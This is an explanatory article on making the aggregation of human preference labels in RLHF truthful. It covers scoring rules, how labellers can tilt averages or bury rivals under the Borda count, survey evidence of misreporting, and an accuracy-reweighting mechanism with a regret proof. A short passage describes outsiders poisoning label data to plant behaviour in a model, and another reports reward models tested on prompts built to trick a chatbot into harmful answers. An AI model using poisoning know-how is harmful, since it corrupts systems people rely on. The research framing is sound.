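# Truthfulness as a Requirement for Aggregating Human Preference Labels in RLHF

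## What it means for label aggregation to be truthful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system using people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a hand-written measure of success. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reason: for many tasks nobody can write a formula that captures what people want, and training against a poor formula tends to produce behaviour that scores well but fails at the task. RLHF is best known for its use in large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

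Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the stages of RLHF in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it on example answers written by people. The result is a policy, which gives the probability of each possible response to a prompt. The developers then collect prompts, obtain two responses to each, and ask human labellers (also called annotators, workers or experts) which is better. In one of the paper's examples, taken from a public dataset, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One response names Jacob Zuma, the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, and the labeller prefers the second. The developers use many such labels to train a reward model, which scores any response. They then adjust the policy so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting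 model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the labels.

Labellers disagree, and several may judge the same pair, so the developers need a rule for combining their reports. This rule, including any weights and payments, is the aggregation mechanism. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that developers elicit feedback through such a mechanism rather than passively observing it, so the mechanism's design affects which preferences they see. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) warns that labellers who know the rule may submit false reports to pull the model towards their own taste. A mechanism is truthful when no labeller can gain by submitting a false report. Truthfulness in this sense concerns the labellers' reports, and a truthful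 mechanism does not by itself make the trained model's answers factually accurate.

### Preference probabilities and score gaps

A choice between two responses doesn't show how sure the labeller was. The preference probability captures this as a number from 0 to 1, representing how likely the labeller thinks it is that the first response is better than the second. The labeller submits a report, which may differ from this probability.

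To turn probabilities into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a score, and the probability p of preferring the first response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

Adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing, so comparisons can only ever reveal gaps. Solving for the gap gives

s₁ − s₂ = ln(p / (1 − p)),

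the logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.5 implies no gap and 0.6 implies a gap of 0.41. At 0.9 the gap is 2.20, and at 0.99 it is 4.60. A labeller who holds 0.6 and reports 0.9 has therefore moved the report by 0.3 and made the implied gap more than five times as large. At a report of exactly 1 the gap is infinite.

The same conversion to log-odds applies in both RLHF and DPO. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) recounts how Azar and colleagues defined a general objective for learning from preferences and showed that, under the Bradley-Terry model, using the log-odds function in it yields both methods. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that, with no restriction on the model, the log-odds minimise the loss function DPO uses. In DPO, the effect of the log-odds on the policy depends on a parameter, β, that controls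 how closely the policy stays to the starting model. Suppose β = 0.5 and one labeller's report reaches the training data unchanged. Compared with the starting model, an exact fit to a report of 0.6 multiplies the odds of the first response against the second by 2.25, while an exact fit to 0.9 multiplies them by 81.

Honest preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose a labeller prefers response A to B with probability 0.6, and B to C with probability 0.6. The two score gaps add up to 0.81, so the model gives a probability of 0.69 for A over C. If the labeller's probability for that pair is also 0.6, the ranking is still consistent, but no set of scores reproduces all three probabilities. Wills and colleagues show that a larger model does not help, because the problem lies in using scores. Truthfulness concerns only whether the developers receive the labeller's actual probabilities,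 and any error introduced by fitting scores to them is separate.

### The definition and the utility it needs

Let q be the preference probability a labeller holds and r the one the labeller reports. Write U(r | q) for the labeller's expected utility from reporting r, worked out with the labeller's own probability q. The mechanism is truthful if

U(q | q) ≥ U(r | q) for every q and every r.

When labellers submit choices instead of numbers, the definition needs a small change. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) treats labels as random draws. A truthful labeller whose probability of preferring the first response is 0.6 picks it in about six out of ten such comparisons, while a strategic labeller draws labels as if they had different preferences. The paper uses the term "strategyproof" and economists prefer "incentive-compatible".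 Both are near-synonyms of "truthful".

The inequality has no definite meaning until U is defined. Papers on RLHF define U differently, so their results are hard to compare.

A labeller's utility U could be their weight in the aggregate. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, assume that labellers want influence and measure it by the weight they accumulate over many rounds of labelling. U could also be the chance of being selected, which matters under rules that adopt a single labeller's report. Kleine Buening and colleagues object to measuring influence over an intermediate estimate. They think people care about what the finished system does, so they define U as the value the labeller places on the resulting policy. Finally, U could be money, if developers pay or charge labellers according to their reports. Which of these is realistic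 depends on who the labellers are. A contractor whose next job depends on an accuracy rating wants weight or money, while a user with strong political views may care only about the policy.

Whether an aggregation rule is truthful can depend on what the labellers are assumed to want. Taking the median of the reports is a standard truthful rule when each person has a favourite point on a line and wants the outcome to be as near to it as possible. Hao and Duan (2024) call the same rule untruthful because the labellers in their model want their own number to be chosen, and so shift their reports towards where they expect the median to fall.

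The standard real-life example of misreporting has been explained in two ways. Some weather forecasters overstate low chances of rain, which is known as wet bias. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, give the example of a 5% chance announced as 25%, and attribute it to audiences' dislike of being surprised by rain. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, describe the same habit as an attempt to gain influence over a platform's combined forecast. These motives correspond to different utilities, so a mechanism that removed one might not affect the other. Hao and Duan also cite workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who falsely claim to own a device or have some experience in order to get better-paid work. Neither case involves preference labels,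 but both show that people misreport to platforms when they benefit from it. This makes the worry about RLHF reasonable, though it doesn't establish how common the problem is there.

Once U is fixed, we can check whether a mechanism is truthful by arithmetic. In an example from Hao and Duan's 2026 paper, a platform learns afterwards which response was better, coded 1 for the first and 0 for the second. A labeller gets a weight of 1 if their report was within 0.2 of that outcome, 0.5 if the error was above 0.2 and up to 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a labeller believes the first response has a 60% chance of being better. Reporting 0.6 gives a 60% chance of a weight of 0.5, so the expected weight is 0.3. Reporting 0.8 or more gives a 60% chance of full weight, so the expected weight is 0.6. Even reporting 0.5, which carries no information, guarantees a weight of 0.5 because the error is 0.5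 either way. The labeller therefore does better by exaggerating or hedging than by reporting honestly, even though the rule seems to reward accuracy.

### Stronger and weaker forms

The inequality above does not specify what the other labellers report. Kleine Buening and colleagues require it to hold whatever data the others submit, which economists call truthfulness in dominant strategies. A labeller then has no need to consider what anyone else does. A weaker requirement is that honesty be the best reply when all the others are honest, so that honest reporting is an equilibrium. A rule that pays a labeller for matching a colleague's choice can meet at most this weaker requirement. If the colleague picks the longer response every time, the labeller earns most by doing the same, and a whole group can settle on that habit. Equilibrium truthfulness therefore depends on what labellers expect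 of each other as well as on the rule.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers call a rule incentive-compatible if the true belief is always a best report, and strictly incentive-compatible if it is always the only best report. A mechanism can meet the weaker condition without giving labellers a reason to be honest. For example, if labellers care only about money and all receive the same fee whatever they submit, the mechanism is truthful because nobody gains by lying, but nobody loses by clicking at random either. Under a strictly truthful mechanism, every misreport leaves the labeller worse off.

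An approximately truthful mechanism allows some gain from misreporting but caps it at a known amount, ε. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this form for their method because the developers must estimate each labeller's preferences from a limited number of comparisons, and the estimation error leaves some room for manipulation. In their setting, the cap shrinks as comparisons accumulate. A designer who accepts a small ε assumes that labellers will not look for a gain that small. ε is measured in units of the labeller's utility, so a figure of 0.01 is hard to interpret without knowing how much the labeller has at stake overall.

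### Scoring a probability against an outcome

The cleanest known way to get strict truthfulness comes from weather forecasting. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) describes how Glenn Brier, in 1950, looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". He chose the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, again coded 1 or 0, so lower scores are better.

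The proof takes a few lines. A labeller who holds q and reports r expects the outcome 1 with probability q, for a loss of (1 − r)², and the outcome 0 with probability 1 − q, for a loss of r². The expected loss is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = r² − 2qr + q = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) measures the labeller's own uncertainty and does not depend on the report r. The term (r − q)² is the penalty for misreporting. It is zero at r = q and positive everywhere else, so the honest report is the unique best one. Waghmare and Ziegel show that any scoring rule splits in this way into an entropy, which depends only on the belief, and a divergence between report and belief. A rule is proper if no report does better in expectation than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*,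 add that proper rules encourage careful assessment as well as honesty.

If the score is instead the plain distance between report and outcome, honest reporting no longer minimises expected loss. The expected loss becomes q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r, or q + (1 − 2q)r, which is a straight line in r. When q is above one half, the line slopes downwards and the loss is lowest at r = 1, so a labeller who believes 0.6 should report 1. The table gives the figures for that labeller under both scores, under the logarithmic score (minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened), and under the stepped weights of Hao and Duan's example.

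| Report (belief is 0.6) | Expected squared loss | Expected logarithmic loss | Expected absolute loss | Expected weight, stepped rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | infinite | 0.40 | 0.6 |

Losses are better when low and weights when high. Only the squared and logarithmic columns are at their best in the honest row.

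Roughgarden and Schrijvers note that FiveThirtyEight, a website that combined election polls, was then rating pollsters mainly by absolute error. They also show how this measure can distort a group's forecast. Suppose one forecaster believes an event has probability 0.49 and another is certain it will happen. Their average belief is close to 0.75, but when scored on absolute error they report 0 and 1, which average to 0.5. Squared error avoids this problem. More generally, Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that a rule that multiplies a labeller's weight after each outcome is truthful exactly when the multiplier is a proper scoring rule. Labellers who collude to maximise their combined expected weight still do best by each reporting honestly, because the total is a sum with a separate term for each of them.

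The guarantee holds only if there is an outcome to score against and the labeller cares about nothing except the score. In Hao and Duan's 2026 paper, road sensors eventually show whether a route was congested, but no such outcome exists for which of two poems is better. Exaggerating from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 0.09 to the labeller's expected squared loss, and a labeller who values the resulting change in the policy at more than that will exaggerate anyway. Moving from 0.6 to 0.65 adds only 0.0025.

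### Why require it

An aggregator can correct for labellers' misreports afterwards if the distortion is known and reversible. Under absolute error it is not reversible, because labellers with beliefs of 0.51 and 0.99 both report 1, and no later step can recover which belief a labeller held.

Training does not filter anything out either. Developers fit reward models and DPO policies by applying the logarithmic score to the model's predictions. This score is strictly proper, meaning that the fit is best when the predicted probabilities match those in the data. If labellers exaggerated, the best-fitting model reproduces the exaggeration.

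Most theoretical guarantees about learning assume honest input. Kleine Buening and colleagues find that earlier work on RLHF with diverse preferences consistently assumes truthful feedback, and prove that in the worst case a single strategic labeller can make the policy learned by one such method almost arbitrarily bad. Dishonest input also weakens guarantees for combining forecasts. A classical algorithm has a long-run loss of at most about twice that of the best forecaster. Roughgarden and Schrijvers observe that when forecasters are self-interested, this bound still holds for the forecasts they report, but the factor can be as high as four under absolute error when loss is measured against their true beliefs.

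An untruthful mechanism can also be unfair to labellers who report honestly. Under the stepped rule, two people with the same belief of 0.6 end up with expected weights of 0.3 and 0.6 only because one of them worked out how to game the rule. This shifts influence to labellers who report strategically, who may have different preferences and don't necessarily have better judgement. A labeller who must guess what colleagues will submit, or where a threshold lies, also has less attention left for reading the two responses. Dominant-strategy truthfulness removes that burden completely, while equilibrium truthfulness removes it only for labellers who trust the others to be honest.

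Truthful reports can still be wrong. A labeller who believes that Jacob Zuma is still president of South Africa, and so gives 0.9 to the response that names him, is reporting truthfully. Scoring against outcomes can expose such a labeller over time, but it cannot supply the knowledge they lack. Truthful reports can also come from an unrepresentative group. Rawat warns that a reward model trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors does not reflect society's preferences, and this holds however honest the contractors are. Kleine Buening and colleagues deal with this problem by assuming that their labellers are representative of the population whose preferences the policy should serve.

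## Averaging the labels, and how one labeller can tilt the result

The simplest aggregation mechanism gives every label the same weight. Hao and Duan describe this as current practice in fine-tuning language models. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, likewise define the pooled preference for a pair of responses as the plain average of the labellers' probabilities. Developers don't have to compute an average for this to happen. Suppose they enter every label in the training data separately and fit a model with the logarithmic score. If rᵢ is labeller i's report, r̄ is the mean of the N reports and p is the model's prediction, the total loss on the pair is

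−Σ [rᵢ ln p + (1 − rᵢ) ln(1 − p)] = −N [r̄ ln p + (1 − r̄) ln(1 − p)].

Only the mean of the reports appears on the right-hand side, and the best fit is p = r̄. When labellers submit choices instead of numbers, each report is 1 or 0 and the mean is the share of labellers who chose the first response.

### One pair, three labellers

Suppose three labellers hold preference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 for the first of two responses. Their honest reports average 0.40, so the second response wins and the score gap is −0.41. If the labeller who holds 0.6 reports 1.0, the average rises to 0.53, the gap becomes +0.13 and the first response wins. Any report above 0.9 would also make the first response win. In DPO with β = 0.5, exactly fitting the honest average multiplies the starting model's odds of the first response against the second by 0.44, while exactly fitting the tilted average multiplies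 them by 1.31.

If each labeller wants the average to land as close as possible to their own probability, their best report is N times that probability minus the sum of the other reports, cut off at 0 and 1. For the labeller at 0.6, this is 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2, so the best available report is 1.0. Hao and Duan's example is a user who rates a response 0 or 10 out of 10 to pull the overall rating towards their real opinion. In a sizeable group, such a user usually only needs to guess whether the average lies above or below their own view.

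The other two labellers can exaggerate too. If both report 0, the average settles at 0.33, and nobody gains by changing their report again. The labeller at 0.6 is now 0.27 away from the average, compared with 0.20 if everyone had been honest. But if only that labeller went back to honesty, the average would fall to 0.20, which is even further from 0.6. The reports now amount to a vote of one against two and no longer show the labellers' graded opinions.

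One labeller has less influence in a larger group, because changing a report by d changes the average of N reports by only d/N. If the honest average is 0.40, the same exaggeration from 0.6 to 1.0 moves the score gap by 0.54 with 3 labellers, about 0.06 with 30, and about 0.006 with 300. Under the distance measure of gain, no labeller can gain more than 1/N, so plain averaging is approximately truthful in a large group.

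That bound covers only one person acting alone. If a fifth of the labellers exaggerate by 0.4 in the same direction, the average moves by 0.08 however large the group is. The bound also applies only to the average, not to the score gap, which is very sensitive when nearly everyone agrees. Suppose 100 labellers all hold 0.01, and one of them reports 1.0. The average rises only from 0.01 to about 0.02, but the gap goes from −4.60 to −3.90, a bigger shift than the one in the group of three. The same response still wins, but the model's confidence falls, and developers may most want confidence on near-unanimous pairs, for instance when one response refuses to help with a crime and the other complies.

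N can also be much smaller than the number of labellers employed. Averaging gives each label equal weight, so someone who labels a tenth of the data has a tenth of the influence. Many pairs have only a few labels, or just one.

Averaging neither discourages labellers from exaggerating, even when the gain is small, nor rewards them for accuracy. Hao and Duan prove that its regret grows in proportion to the number of labelling rounds. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two methods designed for diverse preferences have the same problem.

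### Many responses and the Borda count

If only two responses matter and a labeller is certain which is better, they have nothing to exaggerate and can do no better than choose the one they prefer. But a reward model has to rank many responses, and it learns the ranking from pairwise choices. This gives even a labeller with firm preferences a reason to lie.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, identify the voting rule that pooled preference learning follows without anyone having chosen it. It is the Borda count, in which a voter who ranks n options gives n − 1 points to the top one, n − 2 to the next, and so on down to 0. For pairwise labels they define the Borda count of response a as

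BC(a) = (1/n) Σ p(a, b),

where p(a, b) is the probability that a randomly drawn labeller prefers a to b, and the sum runs over the other responses. Apart from scaling, this is the same rule. Their theorem is that the fitted Bradley-Terry scores put the responses in the same order as their Borda counts.

The proof rests on the condition for a best fit. Write s(a) for the fitted score of a and σ for the logistic function. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to s(a) to zero gives

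Σ σ(s(a) − s(b)) = Σ p(a, b).

The left side is a's expected number of wins against the other responses under the model, and the right side is its number of wins in the data. The expected number rises with a's score, so a response with more wins must have a higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues also allow a penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a best fit exists and leaves the order unchanged.

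The theorem assumes unlimited labels, scores that can take any value, and pairs drawn uniformly at random. If developers show some pairs more often, wins in those pairs count for more, and the ranking can change even if every labeller is honest. Dong and colleagues mention another exception, from earlier work, in which each comparison has a single labeller. RLHF then respects the majority's choice on each pair, which the Borda count doesn't always do.

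Under the Borda count, a labeller can help a favourite by pushing its main rival down the ranking, a tactic called burying. Suppose labellers X and Y rank four responses A, B, C, D, and labeller Z ranks them B, A, C, D. Z can bury A by reporting B, C, D, A. X and Y can retaliate by reporting A, C, D, B.

| Response | Points if all are honest | Points if only Z buries | Points if all three bury |
|---|---|---|---|
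| A | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 3 |

With honest reports, A wins, and two of the three labellers prefer it to B. When Z buries A by falsely placing C and D above it, B wins. Z's label for A against B, the comparison Z cares about, is still honest, so a developer who rechecked that pair would find nothing wrong. If all three labellers bury, C ties for first place, although none of them honestly ranks it above third.

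Voting theorists have known for decades that the Borda count gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues apply this to RLHF. Z needs to know that A is the main rival, which is hard to know from a few random pairs. But a reward model generalises across similar responses, so a labeller can target a type of response instead of a single one, for example by voting against every response that hedges on a political question.

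Labellers with strong preferences have more reason to misreport them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training removes the information. The minority loses far more from this than the majority gains, but a labeller choosing between two responses can't show how much the difference matters. Under the Borda count, each labeller's contribution to a response's score is the share of other responses they rank below it, so they can express a stronger preference only by ranking rival responses lower than they really think they belong.

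The same paper shows on real labels how far a group with its own criterion can move the result. In a public dataset from Anthropic, labellers had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher on 52.4% of these prompts, the harmlessness model on 3.7%, and the model trained on both on 25.1%. These labellers were following instructions, but the fitting procedure would have treated the labels the same way if half the workforce had chosen them strategically.

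### Strategy, noise and poisoning

A label can be false or useless for several reasons. Truthful mechanisms address only strategic misreporting, and they do so by changing the labeller's incentives. A strategic labeller knows their own preference but reports something else because they benefit from doing so.

Random error, by contrast, tends to cancel out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if labellers' errors in valuing responses follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every response, learning from the pooled labels still ranks the responses by their average value. In that case, collecting more labels solves most of the problem.

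Errors from careless labellers only partly cancel out. If a fifth of labellers click at random on a pair where the others' labels average 0.7, the pooled average falls to 0.66. The same response still wins, but the score gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.66. A careless labeller with a fixed habit does more damage than one who clicks at random. Randomising the order of the responses corrects for someone who always clicks on the left, but not for someone who always picks the longer answer. Developers can reduce carelessness through screening, repeated questions and better pay.

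A labeller may also have no preference to report, in which case truthfulness has no clear meaning. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research in which people gave opinions that they didn't hold or had made up on the spot. In two datasets of human feedback, PRISM and PluriHarms, they found that labellers' inconsistency leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent labellers reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend better questions and tests of consistency, such as asking the same thing again in a later session.

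Consistency tests would not catch labellers who exaggerate strategically, and could favour them. An honest labeller whose preference for one response is 0.6, and who picks it 60% of the time, gives two different answers to a repeated question 48% of the time. A labeller who exaggerates that preference to 1.0 always gives the same answer. A filter that removes inconsistent labellers would therefore keep the exaggerator and might drop the honest one.

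Sincere judgements can also shift in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that prolonged psychological strain could change what labellers prefer, and that averaging would not remove this shift even if strain affected each labeller independently. No one has yet tested the argument on data from labellers. If it is right, incentives for honesty would not help, because strained labellers already report what they prefer at the time.

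Poisoning is sabotage by an outsider, who gets labels into the dataset to damage the model or plant a particular behaviour. Rewards for honesty don't deter someone who is willing to lose the reward. A saboteur can also open many accounts, which breaks any guarantee that depends on each account being a separate person. The defences are identity checks, control over who can submit labels, and limits on how much any one source can contribute.

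It is hard to tell these causes apart using only the labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose fitting a range of possible scores to each response instead of a single one, which reveals disagreement. In one version, the responses themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 for the two combined. A wide range still doesn't show whether the people who disagree are sincere. A report of 1.0 could come from someone answering strategically or from someone who is certain. The most convincing evidence of strategy would be reports that change when the incentives change and the responses stay the same.

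### Evidence that people misreport on purpose

The literature on strategic labellers relies heavily on examples of weather forecasters and crowdworkers. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) measured the forecasters' wet bias by comparing 14 months of forecasts for 42 US locations with the rain that fell. When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time. Its short-range forecasts between 40% and 90% were accurate.

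The bias is real, but its cause is uncertain. Bickel and Kim suspect the forecasters' software. Staff changed a verbal description, such as "partly cloudy", rather than the probabilities themselves, and an algorithm adjusted the numbers to match, apparently treating everything below 30% as much the same. The older explanation is that audiences dislike being surprised by rain. It gets some support from The Daily Omnivore's *Wet Bias* (2014), which reports that commercial forecasts showed the bias and those of the National Weather Service, a government agency, did not. Neither explanation involves a forecaster trying to sway a combined forecast, so wet bias is weak support for the idea that labellers exaggerate to gain influence.

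The evidence from crowdwork is stronger. In *Lie for a Dime*, Chandler and Paolacci (2017) ran four studies of false answers to screening questions for paid research on Mechanical Turk. They found that a substantial number of workers lied to qualify, and that some worked out the criteria after being turned away and tried again with new answers. Most screening answers were honest, but when researchers want a rare group, even a low rate of lying can admit more impostors than genuine participants. If 2% of 1,000 workers qualify and 5% of the rest lie, the study admits 20 genuine participants and 49 impostors.

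Wessling, Huber and Netzer invited Mechanical Turk workers who had written more than ten Yelp reviews to take part in a study. Almost 900 began it, and all but 33 left when asked for a screenshot as proof. Some of those who left may have written the reviews but not wanted to provide a screenshot, so the number who lied is unknown.

A randomised experiment comes closest to testing the effect of changing the incentive. Penn LDI's *Payment, Lying, and Research Eligibility*, a blog post by one of the researchers, reports that offering payment led people to lie about whether they qualified for a survey, but that offering more money did not increase lying. According to Lab Manager's *When Research Participation Pays, Some People Lie*, between 10% and 23% of participants misled the researchers, even for small sums. This weakens the case for mechanisms that are only approximately truthful, because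 they rely on labellers ignoring small gains from lying.

Johannes Abeler and co-authors combined 72 experiments from economics, psychology and sociology and concluded that people lie "surprisingly little". The explanation that fits their data is that people want both to be honest and to look honest. The second motive is probably weaker in preference labelling, where nobody can prove that a stated taste is false. On Mechanical Turk, carelessness may be a bigger problem than lying. Kay (2025) cites a study in which about 40% of participants said they lie in surveys. It also cites estimates that 74% to 97% respond carelessly, with a caveat about the highest figure.

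There is little direct evidence that preference labellers misreport deliberately. Hao and Duan write in their 2026 paper that recent studies find workers may misreport their preferences for influence or payment, but the works they cite include designs for payment schemes, which assume misreporting is possible and don't measure it. Their own 2024 simulations used randomly generated preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues studied real labels and found unreliability, but didn't test the labellers' motives.

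### How developers collect labels, and who has a motive

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) describe pooling as still the standard method and point out that it involves no explicit decision about how to settle disagreements. They also note a growing number of proposals to record preferences by individual or by group. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) similarly observe that developers end up with a voting rule, most notably the Borda count, even when they mean to stay neutral.

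Developers also depart from plain averaging in ways that affect labellers' incentives. Ghafouri and colleagues report that developers train reward models to predict the majority label, and filter out or down-weight items on which labellers disagree. A majority label limits the effect of exaggeration. In the group that holds 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, the first labeller can report 1.0 and still have only one vote. A majority label would also have stopped Z, since X and Y would have outvoted Z on A against C and on A against D. However, a 51% majority and a unanimous one produce the same label. Filtering also creates a new way to manipulate the result, because a labeller who can't win a pair may be able to remove it from the training data by disagreeing with everyone else.

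Contractors mostly want pay and further work, so they are more likely to put in little effort or hand the task to a chatbot than to try to shift the model's views. Users, who may care more about the model, also supply labels. Hao and Duan say that the ChatGPT and Gemini mobile apps continuously collect ratings, requests for a new response and follow-up corrections. But each user is one among a very large number, so one who exaggerates has almost no effect unless many others exaggerate in the same direction.

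It is unclear how many labellers in either group know how developers combine their labels. Labellers need some understanding of the rule to bury a rival, but not to exaggerate, which is familiar to anyone who has given a restaurant one star to bring down its average. Labels are most open to manipulation when they come from a small panel of specialists who label the same contested topic, know one another's views and care about the outcome. On a panel of five, each person can move the average by up to 0.2.

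## Reweighting labellers by their past accuracy

Hao and Duan replace the equal weights of plain averaging with weights that shrink as a labeller's errors add up. They released a first version of this mechanism in 2024, presented it at the signal-processing conference ICASSP in 2025, and extended it in 2026.

### The weights and how they change

Labelling runs in rounds of three stages. First, the platform shows all N labellers the same prompts, each with two responses, and every labeller reports a preference probability for each pair. Second, the platform combines the reports into a weighted average,

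label = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is labeller i's current weight, and fine-tunes the model on these labels with DPO. Everyone starts with a weight of 1, so the first round is plain averaging. Third, the platform finds out which response in each pair was in fact better and updates the weights:

new wᵢ = wᵢ × (1 − a × ℓᵢ).

Here ℓᵢ is labeller i's mean squared error over the round's pairs. The step size a is a small positive number that the platform fixes in advance.

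Suppose the three labellers from the previous section report 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, and the first response turns out to be better. Their squared errors are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.49. With a = 0.1, their weights fall to 0.984, 0.951 and 0.951. If they made the same reports in the next round, the label would rise only from 0.400 to 0.402. If the first response kept turning out better on pairs like this one, the label would reach 0.52 after 50 rounds.

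A labeller's utility is the expected total of their own weights over all rounds. With 50 labellers and 20 pairs per round, the platform needs only about 4,000 arithmetic operations to maintain the weights.

### Why honest reports keep the most weight

The update subtracts a multiple of the squared error, so the argument for the quadratic score carries over. A labeller who holds q and reports r on a pair expects their weight to change by the factor

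1 − a[(r − q)² + q(1 − q)],

which is largest at r = q. With a belief of 0.6 and a = 0.1, the expected factor is 0.976 for the truth and 0.960 for a report of 1. The difference builds up over time. If every pair is like this one and the outcomes are independent, an honest labeller expects to have a weight of 0.30 after 50 rounds, and one who always reports 1 expects 0.13.

A labeller's weight depends only on their own reports and the outcomes, so honest reporting is best whatever the others submit. This holds even if the pairs within a round are related, because the mean squared error has a separate term for each pair.

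This part of the mechanism predates RLHF. It is the standard weight update for combining forecasters, with squared error as the loss, and Roughgarden and Schrijvers had already noted that it is truthful. The popular Hedge algorithm, which instead multiplies weights by an exponential of the loss, is not truthful.

The proof also assumes that labellers care about their weight itself, although their influence over the label depends on their share of all labellers' combined weight. Hao and Duan note that the result still holds if labellers care about any increasing function of their expected total weight. It doesn't extend to labellers for whom equal gains in weight aren't always worth the same, such as a contractor who must stay above a cut-off to keep the job. Suppose the platform dismisses anyone whose weight drops by more than 1% in the last round, with a = 0.1. To stay, a labeller must report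 within 0.32 of the outcome on a single pair. A labeller who believes the probability is 0.6 and reports it loses the job whatever the outcome, while reporting 0.7 gives a 60% chance of keeping it. The cut-off therefore rewards exaggeration, as Hao and Duan's stepped rule did when exaggerating doubled the expected weight from 0.3 to 0.6.

Truthfulness also covers only what labellers report, and they may have other choices. Weights never rise, so a labeller who was free to skip pairs would keep the most weight by labelling nothing. If new accounts start at 1, someone whose weight has collapsed would gain by opening another. The platform can charge absentees an average loss and start newcomers low, but a low start is slow to overcome. Hao and Duan prove that a more accurate newcomer overtakes an established labeller in expected weight within

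ln(old weight / new weight) / (a × Δ)

rounds, where Δ is the smallest gap between their expected squared errors in any round. They call this quick. With the step size they recommend for five labellers and 500 rounds, which is 0.053, a newcomer who starts with a tenth of the rival's weight and has an error lower by 0.1 could need 431 rounds.

### Regret against the best labeller

Regret is the platform's total squared error minus that of the labeller who turns out to be most accurate. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average regret per round goes to zero, so in the long run the platform does as well on average as if it had followed that labeller from the start.

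Plain averaging can fail this test. Suppose one of five labellers is always certain and right, while the other four always answer 0.5. The average probability for the better response is 0.6, which gives a squared error of 0.16 in every round. The best labeller's error is zero, so regret grows linearly, reaching 0.16T after T rounds.

Averaging does badly in that case but well in others. Suppose two labellers each know the answers to a different half of the questions and answer 0.5 to the rest. Their average always assigns 0.75 to the better response, for a squared error of 0.0625, while each labeller alone has a mean squared error of 0.125, so regret is negative. A platform whose labellers have complementary knowledge can therefore do better than its best labeller, but a regret guarantee doesn't require it to.

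Hao and Duan use the total weight of all labellers to prove that the reweighting mechanism's regret is at most 3√(T ln N / 2). Let L* be the best labeller's total squared error, and let L̄ be the labellers' weighted average error summed over all rounds.

The final total weight is at least the best labeller's weight, which is a product of factors 1 − aℓ. For x up to 1/2, ln(1 − x) is at least −x − x², so

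ln(final total) ≥ −aL* − a²T.

The total also can't be too large if the labellers with the most weight keep making errors. It starts at N, and each round multiplies it by 1 − a times that round's weighted average error. Hao and Duan bound the logarithm of this factor and obtain

ln(final total) ≤ ln N − aL̄ + a²T/8.

Putting the two inequalities together gives

L̄ − L* ≤ (ln N)/a + 9aT/8.

Because squaring is convex, the squared error of the weighted average is never more than the weighted average of the squared errors, so the platform's regret obeys the same bound. A small step size increases the first term because the platform is slow to drop bad labellers, while a large step size increases the second because the platform overreacts to single rounds. Setting a = (2/3)√(2 ln N / T) makes the terms equal and gives the stated result. The a²T/8 is unnecessary, because ln(1 − x) never exceeds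 −x. Without it, and with a slightly different step size, the bound falls by about 6%, to 2√(T ln N).

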